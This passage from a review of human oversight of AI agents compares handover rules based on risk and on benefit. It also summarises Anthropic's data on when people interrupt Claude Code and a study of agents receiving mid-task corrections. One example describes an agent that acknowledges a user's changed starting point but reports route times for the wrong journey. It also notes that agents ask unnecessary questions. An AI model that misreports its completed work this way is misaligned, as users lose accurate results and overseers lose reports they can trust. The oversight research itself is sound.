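| Expected score if the helper takes over | 0.70 | −0.74 |
| Score for quitting | 0 | 0 |

For agent A, the handover score is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.70. The best choice is to hand over A's task and quit B's. An alarm based only on the risk of failure produces the same response for both agents, so that response must be wrong for at least one of them.

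To measure how much this matters, the researchers replayed recorded runs up to a chosen point and tried all three options from there, since an ordinary record contains only the option that someone took. They then trained two controllers on the same input data with the same method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the score after a handover. Regret, the average difference between the best option's score and the chosen option's score, was 0.51 for the controller trained to predict failure and 0.09 for the one trained to predict the score after a handover.

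A more accurate estimate of risk wouldn't close this gap. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. In a separate test, the researchers corrected a confidence score so that its probabilities closely matched actual success rates. Its average error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The correction changed the scores but not their order, so situations like A and B still looked alike.

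The offline comparison used an expert program as the helper. In a live test on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, GPT-5.4 took over instead:

| Rule for handing over | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When the predicted risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| When the predicted benefit is high | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

Choosing by benefit led to more completed tasks with fewer handovers. But its average score was only 0.03 higher than quitting every task immediately would get, because a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it. The live controller also differed from the risk-based one in more than its training target, so this test doesn't isolate the target's effect. The gain may have come from quitting at better times as well as from better handovers.

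The agents used small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The advantage of choosing by benefit was also much smaller on other benchmarks. Regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics problems, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer.

No person intervened in any of these experiments, but the distinction also applies to people. For the same risk of agent error, a clerk can prevent a wrong refund if they know that order 4417 went out in two parcels, but may be no help otherwise. Researchers could also use the replay method to test Modgil's flagged actions by having people intervene at different points and comparing the results.

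### When people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people choose their moments in real work. It uses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is roughly an episode.)

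Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The data also don't show whether users were watching during turns they didn't interrupt, or whether they interrupted at the right time.

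The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a person often has little time to read the record and interrupt. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A supervisor has time to step in during a turn that long, but also has many more steps to follow.

The agent can also stop on its own. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for Claude's stops and what each requires from the user. Claude itself classified the reasons from a large sample.

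| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Select an option |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Acquire information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Explain the goal |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | Enable the next step |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Accept or refuse an action |

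The stages of automation are easier to recognise across an episode than within a single step. When Claude offers a choice of approaches, the automation of decision selection falls to level 2 or 3 on the ten-point scale. When it asks for test results, a person takes over some information acquisition. An agent loop can therefore return different stages to a person at different times, even though one model does all the agent's reasoning.

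In this arrangement, however, the model decides when the person takes part. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, as the small models in the ask-or-act experiments often did. The agent is also unlikely to ask about a problem it hasn't noticed, such as the missing shipment records.

People most often interrupted Claude to give missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, the person had received enough help to continue alone. Interruptions are therefore often an ordinary part of shared work, and counting them doesn't show how many mistakes people prevented.

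Anthropic also estimated how often people were involved in individual tool calls by its other customers' agents. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to make these estimates, and Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The estimates suggest that people are least involved in the most complex tasks, where there is more for them to check.

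### What an interruption leaves behind

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does the right thing after it is interrupted. They used 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request so that it lacked a detail, contained a mistake or had an unnecessary condition. It also wrote a follow-up message that restored the original meaning, and the researchers checked the results. The agent started on the flawed request and received the follow-up message partway through, normally at 60% of the length of an earlier run on the same request.

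When the message added a missing detail, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Without the message, it completed about 14%. When the message corrected a mistake, the agent completed more than 50% of tasks within about fifteen actions, compared with almost none without the correction. Removing an unnecessary condition made less difference, because agents often succeeded despite the condition.

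These results are more encouraging than the maze experiment, in which telling the model to disregard its earlier reasoning rarely changed its move. Here the agent learned from the messages what was wrong or missing, so it had something specific to act on. Still, the best agent failed on almost half the tasks. Zou and colleagues compared it with an agent that never received the message, not with one that had the full request from the start, so some of those failures may be unrelated to the interruption.

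An agent's earlier actions can interfere with a later change to its task. In one example, a user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent enters a starting point on the map site and requests the route, the user says that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent receives this message, but the form on the page still contains the old starting point. In the successful run, the agent edits the form and recalculates the route before answering. In the unsuccessful run, it may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the form as it was and reports the times for the wrong journey.

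The effect of timing depended on the model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when the message arrived at different points:

| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 |

Zou and colleagues suggest that stronger models can reuse their earlier work, while weaker ones have more trouble with outdated assumptions. Sonnet's decline from the first column to the last is only eight tasks out of 165, so it may be due to chance.

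The experiment doesn't test whether people can supervise agents. Every message contained correct and necessary information and arrived at a preset time, so nobody had to notice a problem or work out how to fix it. The agent could also correct most effects of its earlier actions by changing a form or loading another page. If the clerk mentions the two parcels before the refund runs, the agent only has to drop its plan, but a minute later, after the refund has run, the shop would have to try to recover $62.00 from a customer.
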